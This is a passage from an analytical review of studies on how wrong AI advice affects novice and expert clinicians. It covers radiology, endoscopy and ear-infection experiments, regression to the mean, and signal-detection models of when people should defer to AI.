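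Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, tested 20 radiology residents, ten in their first three years and ten in their fourth or fifth year who had completed a rotation in breast imaging. The residents read 15 invented cases, each with a written description of the patient and the scans and an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. ChatGPT produced the cases and two radiologists checked them. Each case had two versions, one with a fitting estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and the researchers randomly assigned each resident to one set of versions. Because the same cases appeared with both kinds of estimate, differences in difficulty can't explain the result.

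Early-stage residents chose the right next step for the patient, such as a biopsy or a follow-up scan, in 77.3% of cases with a fitting estimate and 45.3% with a misleading one. For advanced residents, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%. The drop was 30.7 points larger for early-stage residents. The researchers did not test that difference directly, but their published confidence intervals imply a margin of roughly 18 points in either direction, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This calculation treats all 300 judgements as independent, but each resident made 15 of them, so the true margin may be wider. For the BI-RADS category, the drops were 18.7 points for early-stage residents and 2.7 for advanced residents. Chance could explain that 16-point difference, which has a margin of about 19 points.

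This experiment also had no unaided readings, but its results still limit how large the loss could have been. If fitting estimates did not lower average accuracy and misleading ones did not raise it, the early-stage residents' unaided accuracy on the next step was between 45.3% and 77.3%, so they could have lost anywhere from 0 to 32 points. Under the same assumption, the advanced residents lost at most 1.3 points, before allowing for sampling error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that advanced residents resisted these errors than of how much the early-stage residents lost.

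Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also report that the odds of following a misleading estimate were about eleven times lower for advanced residents. However, they counted any answer that matched the misleading estimate as automation bias, including mistakes the resident would have made anyway. Early-stage residents probably made many such mistakes, since even with a fitting estimate they put only 44% of the malignant cases in the right BI-RADS group. The researchers take this result as a sign of a skill gap.

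The misleading estimates differed from the fitting ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Advanced residents evidently noticed, since their median confidence in the estimate fell from 5 out of 5 to 1, while early-stage residents' confidence fell only from 4 to 3. Smaller errors might have misled both groups.

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict these two. It showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors in internal and emergency medicine, who see such X-rays often but have less training in reading them. Each doctor received right advice on six cases and wrong advice on two, chosen at random. Radiologists were 40.1 points more accurate with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors 37.5 points, so wrong advice apparently harmed the experts as much as the non-experts.

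But the scoring makes this comparison hard to interpret. Doctors counted as correct if they agreed with right advice or disagreed with wrong advice, whatever diagnosis they offered instead. A group that accepted all advice would therefore score 100% with right advice and 0% with wrong advice, a difference of 100 points. A group that accepted half of the right advice and half of the wrong advice would score 50% on both and show no difference. So the difference measures how readily doctors agreed with advice in general, and on that measure the two groups were alike.

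Radiologists and the other doctors differed in which advice they accepted. Gaube and colleagues report that 28.3% of radiologists and 17.3% of the others rejected both pieces of wrong advice, while 27.5% and 41.7% rejected neither. These shares imply that radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong advice and the others about 62%. Accuracy was 40.1 points higher with right advice than with wrong advice for radiologists and 37.5 points higher for the others, which implies that radiologists accepted about 90% of the right advice and the others about 75%. The radiologists were therefore better at telling good advice from bad, although the differences in accuracy were similar. How much accuracy either group lost is unknown because nobody read the X-rays without advice.

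The researchers called doctors who rejected neither piece of wrong advice "susceptible", but two cases are too few to show that these doctors are a distinct type. If all radiologists had been equally likely to accept wrong advice, about 25% would have accepted it both times by chance, close to the 27.5% observed. Gaube and colleagues also told some participants that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, though human experts had written all of it. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect either group's accuracy, so at least in this experiment, the harm came from the wrong advice itself and not from trust in machines.

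### Studies with unaided readings

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. They read every scan both with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. On ten of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless spot as an aneurysm. Without the AI, inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63.3% of their ratings of these spots, moderately experienced readers in 60.0% and very experienced readers in 63.3%. With the AI, the figure fell to 23.3% for inexperienced readers and 46.7% for moderately experienced readers, but stayed at 63.3% for very experienced readers.

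The inexperienced and the very experienced readers started at the same level, so the inexperienced readers' loss was larger on every scale. This is the clearest support for the idea that experience protects people from wrong advice.

The study is also very small, with three readers in each group. There are 20 ways to divide six readers into two groups of three, so if experience made no difference, every inexperienced reader would still lose more than every very experienced one in one study out of 20. The outcome also partly reflects certainty, so it can change when a reader moves from "certainly not present" to "likely not present", even though the answer is still right. When only yes-or-no answers were counted, the inexperienced readers' decline on healthy patients was not statistically significant.

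Still, doubt affected whether readers recommended follow-up. Inexperienced readers recommended a follow-up MRI scan for nine of 30 false alarms when they read alone and for 21 when they had the AI. Very experienced readers went from eight to six. A recommendation does not always reflect what the doctor believes, though. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on an AI finding for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

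The inexperienced readers also gained most from the AI when it was right. They found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it, while the other two groups already found at least 94% without it.

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers to look for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant judged three examinations drawn at random from a set of 21. They first judged the images alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was a real system that had done well in laboratory tests, but it was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

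When the AI was right, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and qualified radiographers' by 14.7. When it was wrong, students' accuracy fell from 59.0% to 49.4% (9.6 points) and radiographers' from 68.6% to 64.3% (4.3 points). Across all participants, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 4.8. The break-even accuracy is therefore about 26% overall (4.8 / 18.2), 42% for students and 23% for radiographers. The AI was wrong on nine of 21 examinations but was still accurate enough to help both groups on average.

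Participants first answered image by image, then gave a final answer on the whole examination after seeing all its images again. Seeing the images a second time may have inflated the gain in these figures and hidden some of the loss.

The difference between the students' loss and the radiographers' is even less certain. Rainey and colleagues averaged the percentages for each examination, regardless of how many people had judged it. If all the decisions are pooled instead, students went from 81 right out of 146 to 26 out of 53, a loss of 6.4 percentage points, and radiographers went from 66 out of 109 to 22 out of 39, a loss of 4.1. Pooling shrinks the difference between the two losses from 5.3 points to about 2, with a margin of error of about 24 points. There is firmer evidence that students were more willing to change their minds. They reported doing so after 32.7% of the AI's diagnoses,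 compared with 19.3% for the radiographers, a statistically significant difference.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) had many more participants but only three wrong AI suggestions. In Sweden, 259 primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed middle ear infections from 21 photographs of eardrums, first alone and immediately afterwards with suggestions from a fictitious AI. On the three photographs where the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 35% to 17% among students, from 40% to 24% among doctors with up to five years' experience, from 42% to 27% among those with six to ten years, and from 56% to 36% among those with eleven or more.

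The most experienced doctors in Hedman and colleagues' study lost 20 points of accuracy when the AI's suggestions were wrong, more than any other group. The researchers nevertheless conclude that wrong suggestions misled less experienced participants more often and did not mislead the most experienced doctors. They base this on an index that divides the number of right answers people abandoned after wrong advice by the number they kept, and they take a value above 1 to mean that the AI misled people. The index was 1.4 for students and 0.9 for the most experienced doctors, which means that students abandoned 58% of their right answers and these doctors abandoned 47%. The doctors still lost slightly more accuracy because they had more right answers to lose.

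Experts were not visibly better protected from wrong AI advice than non-experts in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025). Four experts and 18 non-experts judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can develop into cancer, with and without a real AI system. In the published counts for videos that the AI got wrong, non-experts made 52 correct judgements out of 112 alone and 41 with the AI, a loss of 9.8 percentage points. Experts made 18 out of 42 alone and 14 with the AI, a loss of 9.5 points.

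The experts did differ from the non-experts when the AI was right. In five of their 21 changes of mind on these videos, the experts abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI agreed with, compared with six of 76 for the non-experts. Roser and colleagues report this difference as significant (p = 0.042) and suggest algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm, as the explanation. Five judgements by four people are a weak basis for that, and someone who drops a right answer that the AI supports may have seen the video differently the second time. It is more telling that right advice corrected 28% of the experts' mistakes and 38% of the non-experts'.

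Calling these participants "experts" may also overstate their skill. Without the AI, experts were right on 76% of the videos that the AI judged correctly, and non-experts on 71%. On the videos that the AI got wrong, which were evidently hard for everyone, experts scored 43% and non-experts 46%. Experts' extra skill cannot protect them from wrong AI advice if it disappears on the cases where the AI fails.

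A further study from 2026 shows that experienced readers can catch far fewer cancers when the AI misses them, though it had only one group of readers and so cannot compare levels of experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers judged 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI. In the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, fell from 71% to 39%. The readers had significant experience with mammograms, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, but little experience with AI.

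In the 14 cases where the AI had marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 21% of the women on their own and 39% with the AI. The AI displayed any region that it scored at 10 or more out of 100, and readers may have taken low scores as reassurance. In an example that AuntMinnie reproduces, the AI marked a healthy woman's mammogram in three places with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm dropped from six to two. If the low scores did reassure readers, then they took as roughly correct the same marks that the researchers counted as wrong advice. Alternatively, the AI may have made readers less inclined to recall women in general, which would explain both the missed cancers and the fewer false alarms.

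### Average effects and regression to the mean

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, investigated which radiologists benefit from AI. They used data from 140 radiologists who had read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. Both the radiologists and the AI gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. The reference standard was the average probability given by five experienced chest radiologists. A radiologist's error is the distance between their probability and that average. The effect of the AI is the radiologist's error without it minus their error with it, so a positive number means an improvement.

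The effect varied among radiologists, from a worsening of 1.3 points to an improvement of 1.4. If Yu and colleagues had known in advance who would benefit most, they could have split the radiologists into two halves whose average effects differed by 0.83 points. They tried to predict this from years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools, but none of the three was a useful predictor. When they combined all three, the half they expected to benefit less improved by 0.09 points and the half they expected to benefit more improved by 0.07.

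They then tested unaided skill, which requires care because of regression to the mean. Suppose two radiologists both have a true average error of 10, and AI makes no difference to either. On a limited set of cases without AI, the first is unlucky and averages 12, while the second is lucky and averages 8. With AI, their luck evens out and both average 10. The first now appears to have improved by 2 points and the second to have got worse by 2. A researcher who compares unaided error with the effect of AI will wrongly conclude that AI helps weak readers and harms strong ones.

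With many radiologists, some of the differences between them are real and some are luck. Researchers would typically fit a line that predicts the effect of the AI from each reader's unaided error. Yu and colleagues derive what the slope of that line will be. Let V be the variance of the radiologists' true unaided errors, N the variance that luck adds to them, and C the true covariance between unaided error and the effect of AI. The slope is then

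(C + N) / (V + N)

If skill has nothing to do with the effect of AI, C is zero, but the slope is still N / (V + N). When luck contributes half as much variance as real skill, for example, the slope is one third, even though the true slope is zero. When Yu and colleagues ignored this problem, they found a highly significant slope of 0.31 in their own data, which would have meant that each extra point of unaided error brought almost a third of a point more benefit.

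Their remedy, split sampling, measures skill on one set of cases and the effect of AI on another. They set aside one case that a radiologist had read without AI and used the radiologist's average error on all the other unaided cases as the measure of skill. They then compared the error on the set-aside case with the radiologist's error when using AI, and repeated the procedure for every case. Bad luck on the other cases doesn't predict bad luck on the set-aside case, so N drops out of the top of the fraction. It remains at the bottom, where it makes the slope too flat, and the researchers corrected for that separately.

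After this, the slope was no longer significant. When readers were split into five bands from most to least accurate, the average effects of AI were −0.3, −0.2, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.4 points, with no clear trend. The better readers also tended to stay better when everyone had AI.

Regression to the mean would distort a study in a different way if it measured how much accuracy readers lose when AI advice is wrong. Readers who do well on the cases the AI gets wrong partly through luck will do worse on them the next time, with or without advice. If researchers grouped readers by those scores, the top scorers would seem to lose the most from wrong advice, which would hide any protection that skill offers. Studies that group readers by job title or years in practice, as the other studies in this section do, largely avoid this problem.

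Whether the AI was right mattered far more than who was using it. Readers' errors shrank by 0.7 points on average when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, but grew by 16.8 points when it was off by more than 80. The direction of the AI's error also mattered. Readers still improved by two or three points when its probability was up to 60 points too low, but got worse by about three points or more when it was over 20 points too high. In the 2026 mammography study, however, the AI's misses made readers less accurate, while its false alarms did not. Which kind of mistake is worse evidently depends on the task and on the mistakes readers already tend to make.

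### Reconciling the results

Yu and colleagues tested the average effect of AI over all cases, so their result is compatible with the claim that wrong advice harms weaker readers most. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, weaker readers gain 10 points when it is right and lose 24 when it is wrong, and stronger readers gain 6 and lose 8. The average effect is then a gain of 3.2 points for both groups (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 24 and 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 8). Skill would not predict the average effect, even though weaker readers lose three times as much from wrong advice.

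*Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on collapsed lungs, argues in its discussion section that benefit and risk are concentrated in the same junior doctors. But it takes the benefit from one study and the risk from Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, so it does not show that both occur in the same people. Among the studies with unaided readings, only the aneurysm study clearly shows a larger gain and a larger loss in one group. Rainey and colleagues' students lost more than the radiographers without gaining more, and Roser and colleagues' non-experts gained more than the experts but lost about the same. Cancellation between gains and losses could therefore explain Yu and colleagues' result, but nobody has shown that it does.

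Another, simpler explanation is that the AI was rarely badly wrong. In Yu and colleagues' data, it was off by more than 80 points in 371 of roughly 215,000 judgements, so even if those errors harmed weaker readers far more than stronger ones, the average effect would barely change. Checking for such a difference would require comparing skill groups on those cases alone, and 371 judgements spread over 140 radiologists are probably too few.

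The studies with unaided readings allow a more direct comparison. The table shows how the least and most experienced groups in each study did on cases where the AI was wrong. For the aneurysm study, the percentages are the share of ratings that were "certainly not present".

| Study and group | Without AI | With AI | Loss in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm study, inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% | 40.0 | 63% |
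| Aneurysm study, very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% | 0 | 0% |
| Rainey and colleagues, students | 59.0% | 49.4% | 9.6 | 16% |
| Rainey and colleagues, qualified | 68.6% | 64.3% | 4.3 | 6% |
| Hedman and colleagues, students | 35% | 17% | 18 | 51% |
| Hedman and colleagues, eleven or more years | 56% | 36% | 20 | 36% |
| Roser and colleagues, non-experts | 46.4% | 36.6% | 9.8 | 21% |
| Roser and colleagues, experts | 42.9% | 33.3% | 9.5 | 22% |

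In one of the four studies, less experienced readers lost clearly more accuracy in percentage points than experienced readers. They lost somewhat more in another and about as much in the other two. As a share of the accuracy they had to lose, they lost more in three of the four. Less experienced readers therefore seem to be more easily led by wrong advice, but they do not consistently lose more accuracy. Dratsch and colleagues and Dusunceli Atman and colleagues found large differences, which are compatible with this because they combine losses with gains.

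None of the four studies in the table reports a formal test of whether the loss differs between groups. In the aneurysm study, the researchers tested each group separately and found a significant change only in the inexperienced one, which does not establish a difference between the groups. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* does report a significant interaction between the correctness of the AI and whether clinicians had completed their training (p = 0.031), but this again compares wrong advice with right advice, not with unaided judgement. Sánchez, who reviewed the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or limited designs and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right, and it applies even more to differences in harm between groups, which are harder to measure.

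Most of the studies also made wrong advice unusually common. The AI's suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in Dratsch and colleagues' main set and for half of the cases judged by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' residents. Half of the aneurysm scans contained a false alarm. Readers may notice so many errors and become warier than they would be in a hospital. In Rainey and colleagues' study, trust in the AI dropped by 0.7 points on a five-point scale after only three examinations. But Dratsch and colleagues and the aneurysm researchers first showed readers only correct AI output, which may have made the readers too trusting. If experienced readers are quicker to notice that a system is unreliable, a high error rate would exaggerate their advantage, and they might do no better than novices with a system that is rarely wrong.

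Invented errors could also exaggerate how much expertise protects against wrong advice. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues made their misleading estimates differ sharply from the written findings, so a well-trained resident could spot the conflict. Real systems often fail where the image itself is ambiguous. The AI for Barrett's oesophagus did, and in those cases experts scored no higher than non-experts before seeing its advice and lost just as much afterwards. But real systems can also fail on images that are comparatively easy for people. Before Rainey and colleagues' participants saw any AI output, they did better on the X-rays that the AI got wrong (62.3%) than on those it got right (49.2%), so qualified radiographers had a chance to use what they knew.

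## Deferring to advice and telling right advice from wrong

Deferring to an AI can be sensible even when it means giving up a right answer for a wrong one, as it was for the junior radiologist who was torn between two categories and knew that the software was usually right. Less skilled people have more reason to defer, so wrong advice can hurt them more than it hurts experts, even if they reason just as well.

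### A model of deference

Suppose a task has two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The evaluator is right a share u of the time, and their errors are independent of the AI's. When the two agree, the evaluator keeps the answer. When they disagree, the evaluator adopts the AI's answer a share d of the time, without any idea which disagreements the AI is right about. This is the same as handing a random share d of all cases to the AI and deciding the rest alone, so final accuracy is

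(1 − d)·u + d·0.80 = u + d·(0.80 − u)

The term in parentheses is the expertise gap. A novice who is right 60% of the time ends up with an accuracy of 0.60 + 0.20d, and an expert who is right 90% of the time ends up with 0.90 − 0.10d.

| Evaluator and deference | Overall accuracy | Accuracy where the AI is right | Accuracy where the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, never defers | 60% | 60% | 60% |
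| Novice, defers half the time | 70% | 80% | 30% |
| Novice, always defers | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Expert, never defers | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Expert, defers half the time | 85% | 95% | 45% |
| Expert, always defers | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The novice does best by always deferring to the AI, which adds 20 points to overall accuracy but reduces accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong from 60% to zero. The expert does best by never deferring and loses no accuracy on those cases. Both follow the same rule, which is to side with whoever is more likely to be right. The AI is right in 73% of its disagreements with the novice but only 31% of its disagreements with the expert. A researcher who measured only the loss from wrong advice would find 60 points for the novice and none for the expert, and might mistakenly conclude that inexperience makes people gullible.

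A novice who defers to the AI in only some disagreements, chosen at random, does worse than one who always defers. Following the AI in 73% of disagreements, to match how often it is right in them, would give the novice an accuracy of about 75% instead of 80%.

If the AI were right 95% of the time, the expert should always defer too, and would then lose 90 percentage points of accuracy on the cases it got wrong. In this model, whether an evaluator should defer depends on the gap between the AI's accuracy and their own, and how much accuracy they lose on the AI's errors depends on their unaided skill.

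### When some errors cost more

The best policy can change if some errors are worse than others. For every 100 cases, a novice who never defers will miss 32 corrections, meaning cases where the novice was wrong and the AI was right. Always deferring avoids all 32 but adds 12 accepted errors, where the novice was right and gave in to wrong advice. It therefore stops paying once an accepted error costs more than 32 / 12, or about 2.7, times as much as a missed correction. With p for the AI's accuracy, the general formula is the AI's odds of being right divided by the evaluator's:

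[p / (1 − p)] / [u / (1 − u)]

The ratio is 4 / 1.5 for the novice and 4 / 9 for the expert, so the expert should defer only if a missed correction does at least 2.25 times as much harm as an accepted error. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the novice's ratio rises to 66, so a weak evaluator should usually defer even if accepted errors are very harmful.

The harm from a mistake can also depend on what the AI advises. Since a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, a novice reading mammograms might accept the AI's advice to recall a woman for more tests, but not its advice to send her home. The novice would look deferential in a study where the AI's errors were false alarms and stubborn in one where they were missed cancers, even if they understood the images equally well in both.

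### Discrimination

So far the evaluator has had no idea which advice is wrong. In practice, people often have some idea. Let r be the share of right advice that the evaluator follows in disagreements, and w the share of wrong advice. Discrimination is r − w. With independent errors, final accuracy becomes

u + p·(1 − u)·r − (1 − p)·u·w

For the novice, this is 0.60 + 0.32r − 0.12w. To do better than copying the AI, the novice must reject wrong advice at more than 2.7 times the rate of right advice. Rejecting 30% of wrong advice would be enough if the novice also rejected 10% of right advice, but not if they rejected 15%.

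An evaluator can tell right advice from wrong without knowing anything about the AI's weaknesses. Suppose the novice is 95% accurate on a fifth of the cases, is close to guessing on the rest, and knows which are which. Their overall accuracy is still 60%. If they kept their own answers on the familiar cases and deferred on the others, they would reach 83%, which is more than the AI alone. But their accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong would fall from 60% to 19%.

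Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, separates this ability from the willingness to defer. The evaluator has some evidence about whether the advice is right and follows it when that evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ (and unrelated to the d above), is the distance between the typical evidence for right advice and the typical evidence for wrong advice, measured in standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas. Applied to advice, they are

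d′ = z(r) − z(w)

c = −½·[z(r) + z(w)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and c, the criterion, gives the position of the threshold. A positive c means the evaluator is reluctant to follow advice. The best threshold depends on how often the AI is right in disagreements and on what each outcome is worth. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains the effect of outcome values for people working with automated aids.

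The table shows what happens if each evaluator chooses the threshold that gives the highest overall accuracy, with the AI again right 80% of the time.

| | Novice, d′ = 1 | Expert, d′ = 1 | Novice, d′ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 93% | 38% | 93% |
| Wrong advice followed | 68% | 9% | 31% |
| Loss where the AI is wrong | 41 points | 9 points | 18 points |
| Overall accuracy | 81.6% | 91.3% | 86.2% |

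In the first two columns, the novice and the expert are equally good at telling right advice from wrong, and both use that ability as well as possible, but the novice still loses more than four times as much. A stricter threshold would reduce the loss, but the novice would then reject more right advice and do worse overall. Better discrimination can reduce both the wrong advice followed and the right advice rejected. With a sensitivity of 2, the novice follows just as much right advice and less than half as much wrong advice.

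Berger and colleagues also used signal detection theory to interpret their ten datasets. When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they followed 34% of its right advice and 20% of its wrong advice. The researchers conclude that people discriminated too poorly and relied on the AI too little. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of 0.63. For the independent tie-breakers, who never saw the advice, d′ is almost the same, at about 0.48, but c is −0.31. The tie-breakers' advantage therefore seems to have come mostly from siding with the AI more often, and only slightly from being better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This calculation is rough because it uses averages over ten quite different tasks.

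The assistant can also help people tell its right advice from its wrong advice. *Beyond Accuracy*, the paper with the moving-dots experiment, shows mathematically that a less accurate AI can be more useful than a more accurate one if its confidence is a better guide to when it is right. Suppose an AI is right only 70% of the time but marks all its wrong answers, and no others, as uncertain. A novice who follows it when it is certain, and decides alone with 60% accuracy when it isn't, would be right 88% of the time (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.60). The same novice could get only 80% by copying the more accurate AI.

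### The two reliance rates

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that many later studies have adopted. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the advice when their first answer is wrong and the advice is right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their first answer when it is right and the advice is wrong. In the notation above, these are r and 1 − w, so discrimination is their sum minus 100%.

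Neither rate is informative alone, because someone who ignores all advice has a self-reliance of 100%, and someone who accepts all advice has an AI reliance of 100%. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice that was wrong half the time. Among participants who saw only the AI's verdict, self-reliance was 71.9% and AI reliance 29.6%. These participants followed 28.1% of the wrong advice and 29.6% of the right advice, so they hardly discriminated between the two. Their self-reliance was high because they resisted most advice, though the researchers took it as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

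Other participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their AI reliance was 38.9% and their self-reliance 69.5%, so their discrimination was 8.3 points, compared with 1.5 without the explanations. Schemmer and colleagues argue that explanations did more than make people rely on the AI more often, because self-reliance did not fall significantly. But a non-significant fall is weak evidence that self-reliance stayed the same. If the two rates vary independently, the published test results imply a margin of error of roughly 12 points in either direction for the 6.8-point increase in discrimination. The explanations may have helped people discriminate, or they may only have lowered the threshold for following the AI's advice.

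*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* gives clearer signs of a lower threshold for deferring to advice. Explanations that included examples raised AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, and lowered self-reliance compared with no explanation. By contrast, high-ability participants had higher rates of both AI reliance and self-reliance on complex cases than on simple ones. A shift in threshold alone cannot raise both rates, so these participants must have been better at telling right advice from wrong on the complex cases.

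Guo and colleagues measure how much each of the two problems reduces the payoff. They start with an ideal decision-maker who sees the person's answer and the AI's, and knows how likely each is to be right in every case. They then require this decision-maker to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but in the cases where doing so helps most. Any resulting drop in payoff is reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The remaining gap between this restricted decision-maker's payoff and the real person's is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

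Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who gave people law-school admission questions and an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but that this lowered their payoff very little. Nearly all of the lost payoff came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions. However, the main calculation lets the ideal decision-maker learn from the outcomes of the same cases it is judged on, so some of the discrimination loss may be impossible for any real person to avoid. Guo and colleagues report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious version.

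### Richer advice, more agreement

Showing people more of how an AI reached its answer could in principle help them spot its mistakes. The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with four displays. The simplest showed only the AI's overall verdict. The most detailed also showed separate verdicts on the photographs and the technical details, with a written explanation for each of the three verdicts. Of the other two displays, one added only the separate verdicts and the other added only a written explanation.

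The share of right advice that people followed rose from 67.8% with the plainest display to 77.4% with the richest, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. They therefore followed 9.6 points more of the right advice and 8.4 points more of the wrong advice. The two increases would have been equal if people had agreed with the AI more often regardless of whether it was right. The signal detection formulas give a d′ of 0.31 for the plainest display and 0.38 for the richest, so almost all of the change was in the threshold for following advice.

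These rates only approximate r and w because participants gave no first answer, so "following" includes cases where they would have chosen the same answer anyway. Someone who never looked at the advice and was right 56% of the time would seem to follow 56% of the right advice and 44% of the wrong advice, a difference of 12 points, which is about as large as the one in the experiment. Participants' apparent ability to tell right advice from wrong could therefore come entirely from their own knowledge of cars.

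Overall accuracy still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, because people agreed more often with the AI, which was right about 75% of the listings. Copying it every time would have raised accuracy further. The same shift would have lowered accuracy if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time. Even with this AI, the shift would have done more harm than good if following wrong advice were over three and a half times as harmful as rejecting right advice.

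Showing people the separate verdicts had most of its effect on listings where the verdicts from the photographs and the technical details agreed. On those listings, it raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but reduced the share of wrong advice they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. Where the verdicts conflicted, seeing them changed almost nothing. People treated agreement as confirmation that the AI was right, even though the researchers had chosen the listings so that it was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted.

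Conflict between the verdicts did not predict errors, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn to use it as a warning if it did. Participants were also never told whether they had been right. Wrong advice was a third as common as right advice, so the fall in overriding wrong advice is less certain than the rise in following right advice. On listings where the AI was wrong, the differences across the four displays were not statistically significant (p = 0.218), but the difference between people who saw the separate verdicts and people who did not was (p = 0.040).

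### Teams compared with their members

If evaluators could not tell right advice from wrong at all, a person working with an AI would always score between the person's accuracy and the AI's, because they would in effect be handing over a random share of cases. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides data that can test this prediction. It combines 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations.

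On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). In the experiments where the AI was better, the combination beat people alone by 0.74 but fell short of the AI by 0.54. The model predicts this pattern for people who defer, but not always, to a stronger AI. In the experiments where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), which can't happen if people defer without telling right advice from wrong.

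Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with two tasks from a single paper. Both tasks used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was 73% accurate on each. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. They could have scored the same without telling right advice from wrong, by following the AI in a random 78% of disagreements. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. This is higher than either the people or the AI scored alone, so it required some ability to tell right advice from wrong. However, in some cases participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on that type of image or review. People may have judged the advice on birds better because these descriptions were more useful for birds, rather than because they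 were more skilled at the task.

A general reluctance to switch could also explain the pattern. Suppose people always follow 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice, the averages in Berger and colleagues' datasets. If the person is right 75% of the time and the AI 70%, they will score about 76% together, better than either alone. If the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 75%, they will score about 74%, better than the person but worse than the AI. Discrimination and threshold are the same in both cases. Reluctant people keep most of their own right answers and gain a few corrections, so the pair beats its better member only when that member is the person. Vaccaro and colleagues' result therefore shows that people discriminate to some extent, but not that stronger people discriminate better.

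The result for stronger people may not hold for newer AI either. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by October 2026. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35), although the second figure uses only 171 comparisons. The combination beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where people were stronger. In 2024, the same comparison gave an advantage of 0.46 where people were stronger, since people alone were then the better of the two. The researchers describe this analysis of AutoAnalysis data as exploratory because the experiments also differed in many other ways. Still, both reviews support the part of the account that matters most for weak evaluators,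 which is that they gain from a stronger AI but do worse than it would alone.

### Shared errors

In the model, the evaluator and the AI err independently, but in practice the same cases are often hard for both. This overlap does not change overall accuracy when the evaluator defers on a random share of cases, so the novice's accuracy is still 0.60 + 0.20d and the novice should still defer.

Overlap between the novice's errors and the AI's does strengthen the case for deference, because the novice loses less by accepting wrong advice. Suppose the novice is right on 65% of the cases the AI gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong, which still averages 60%. Always deferring now lowers the novice's accuracy on the AI-wrong cases by 40 points instead of 60. Deference remains worthwhile until an accepted error does 3.5 times as much harm as a missed correction, up from 2.7.

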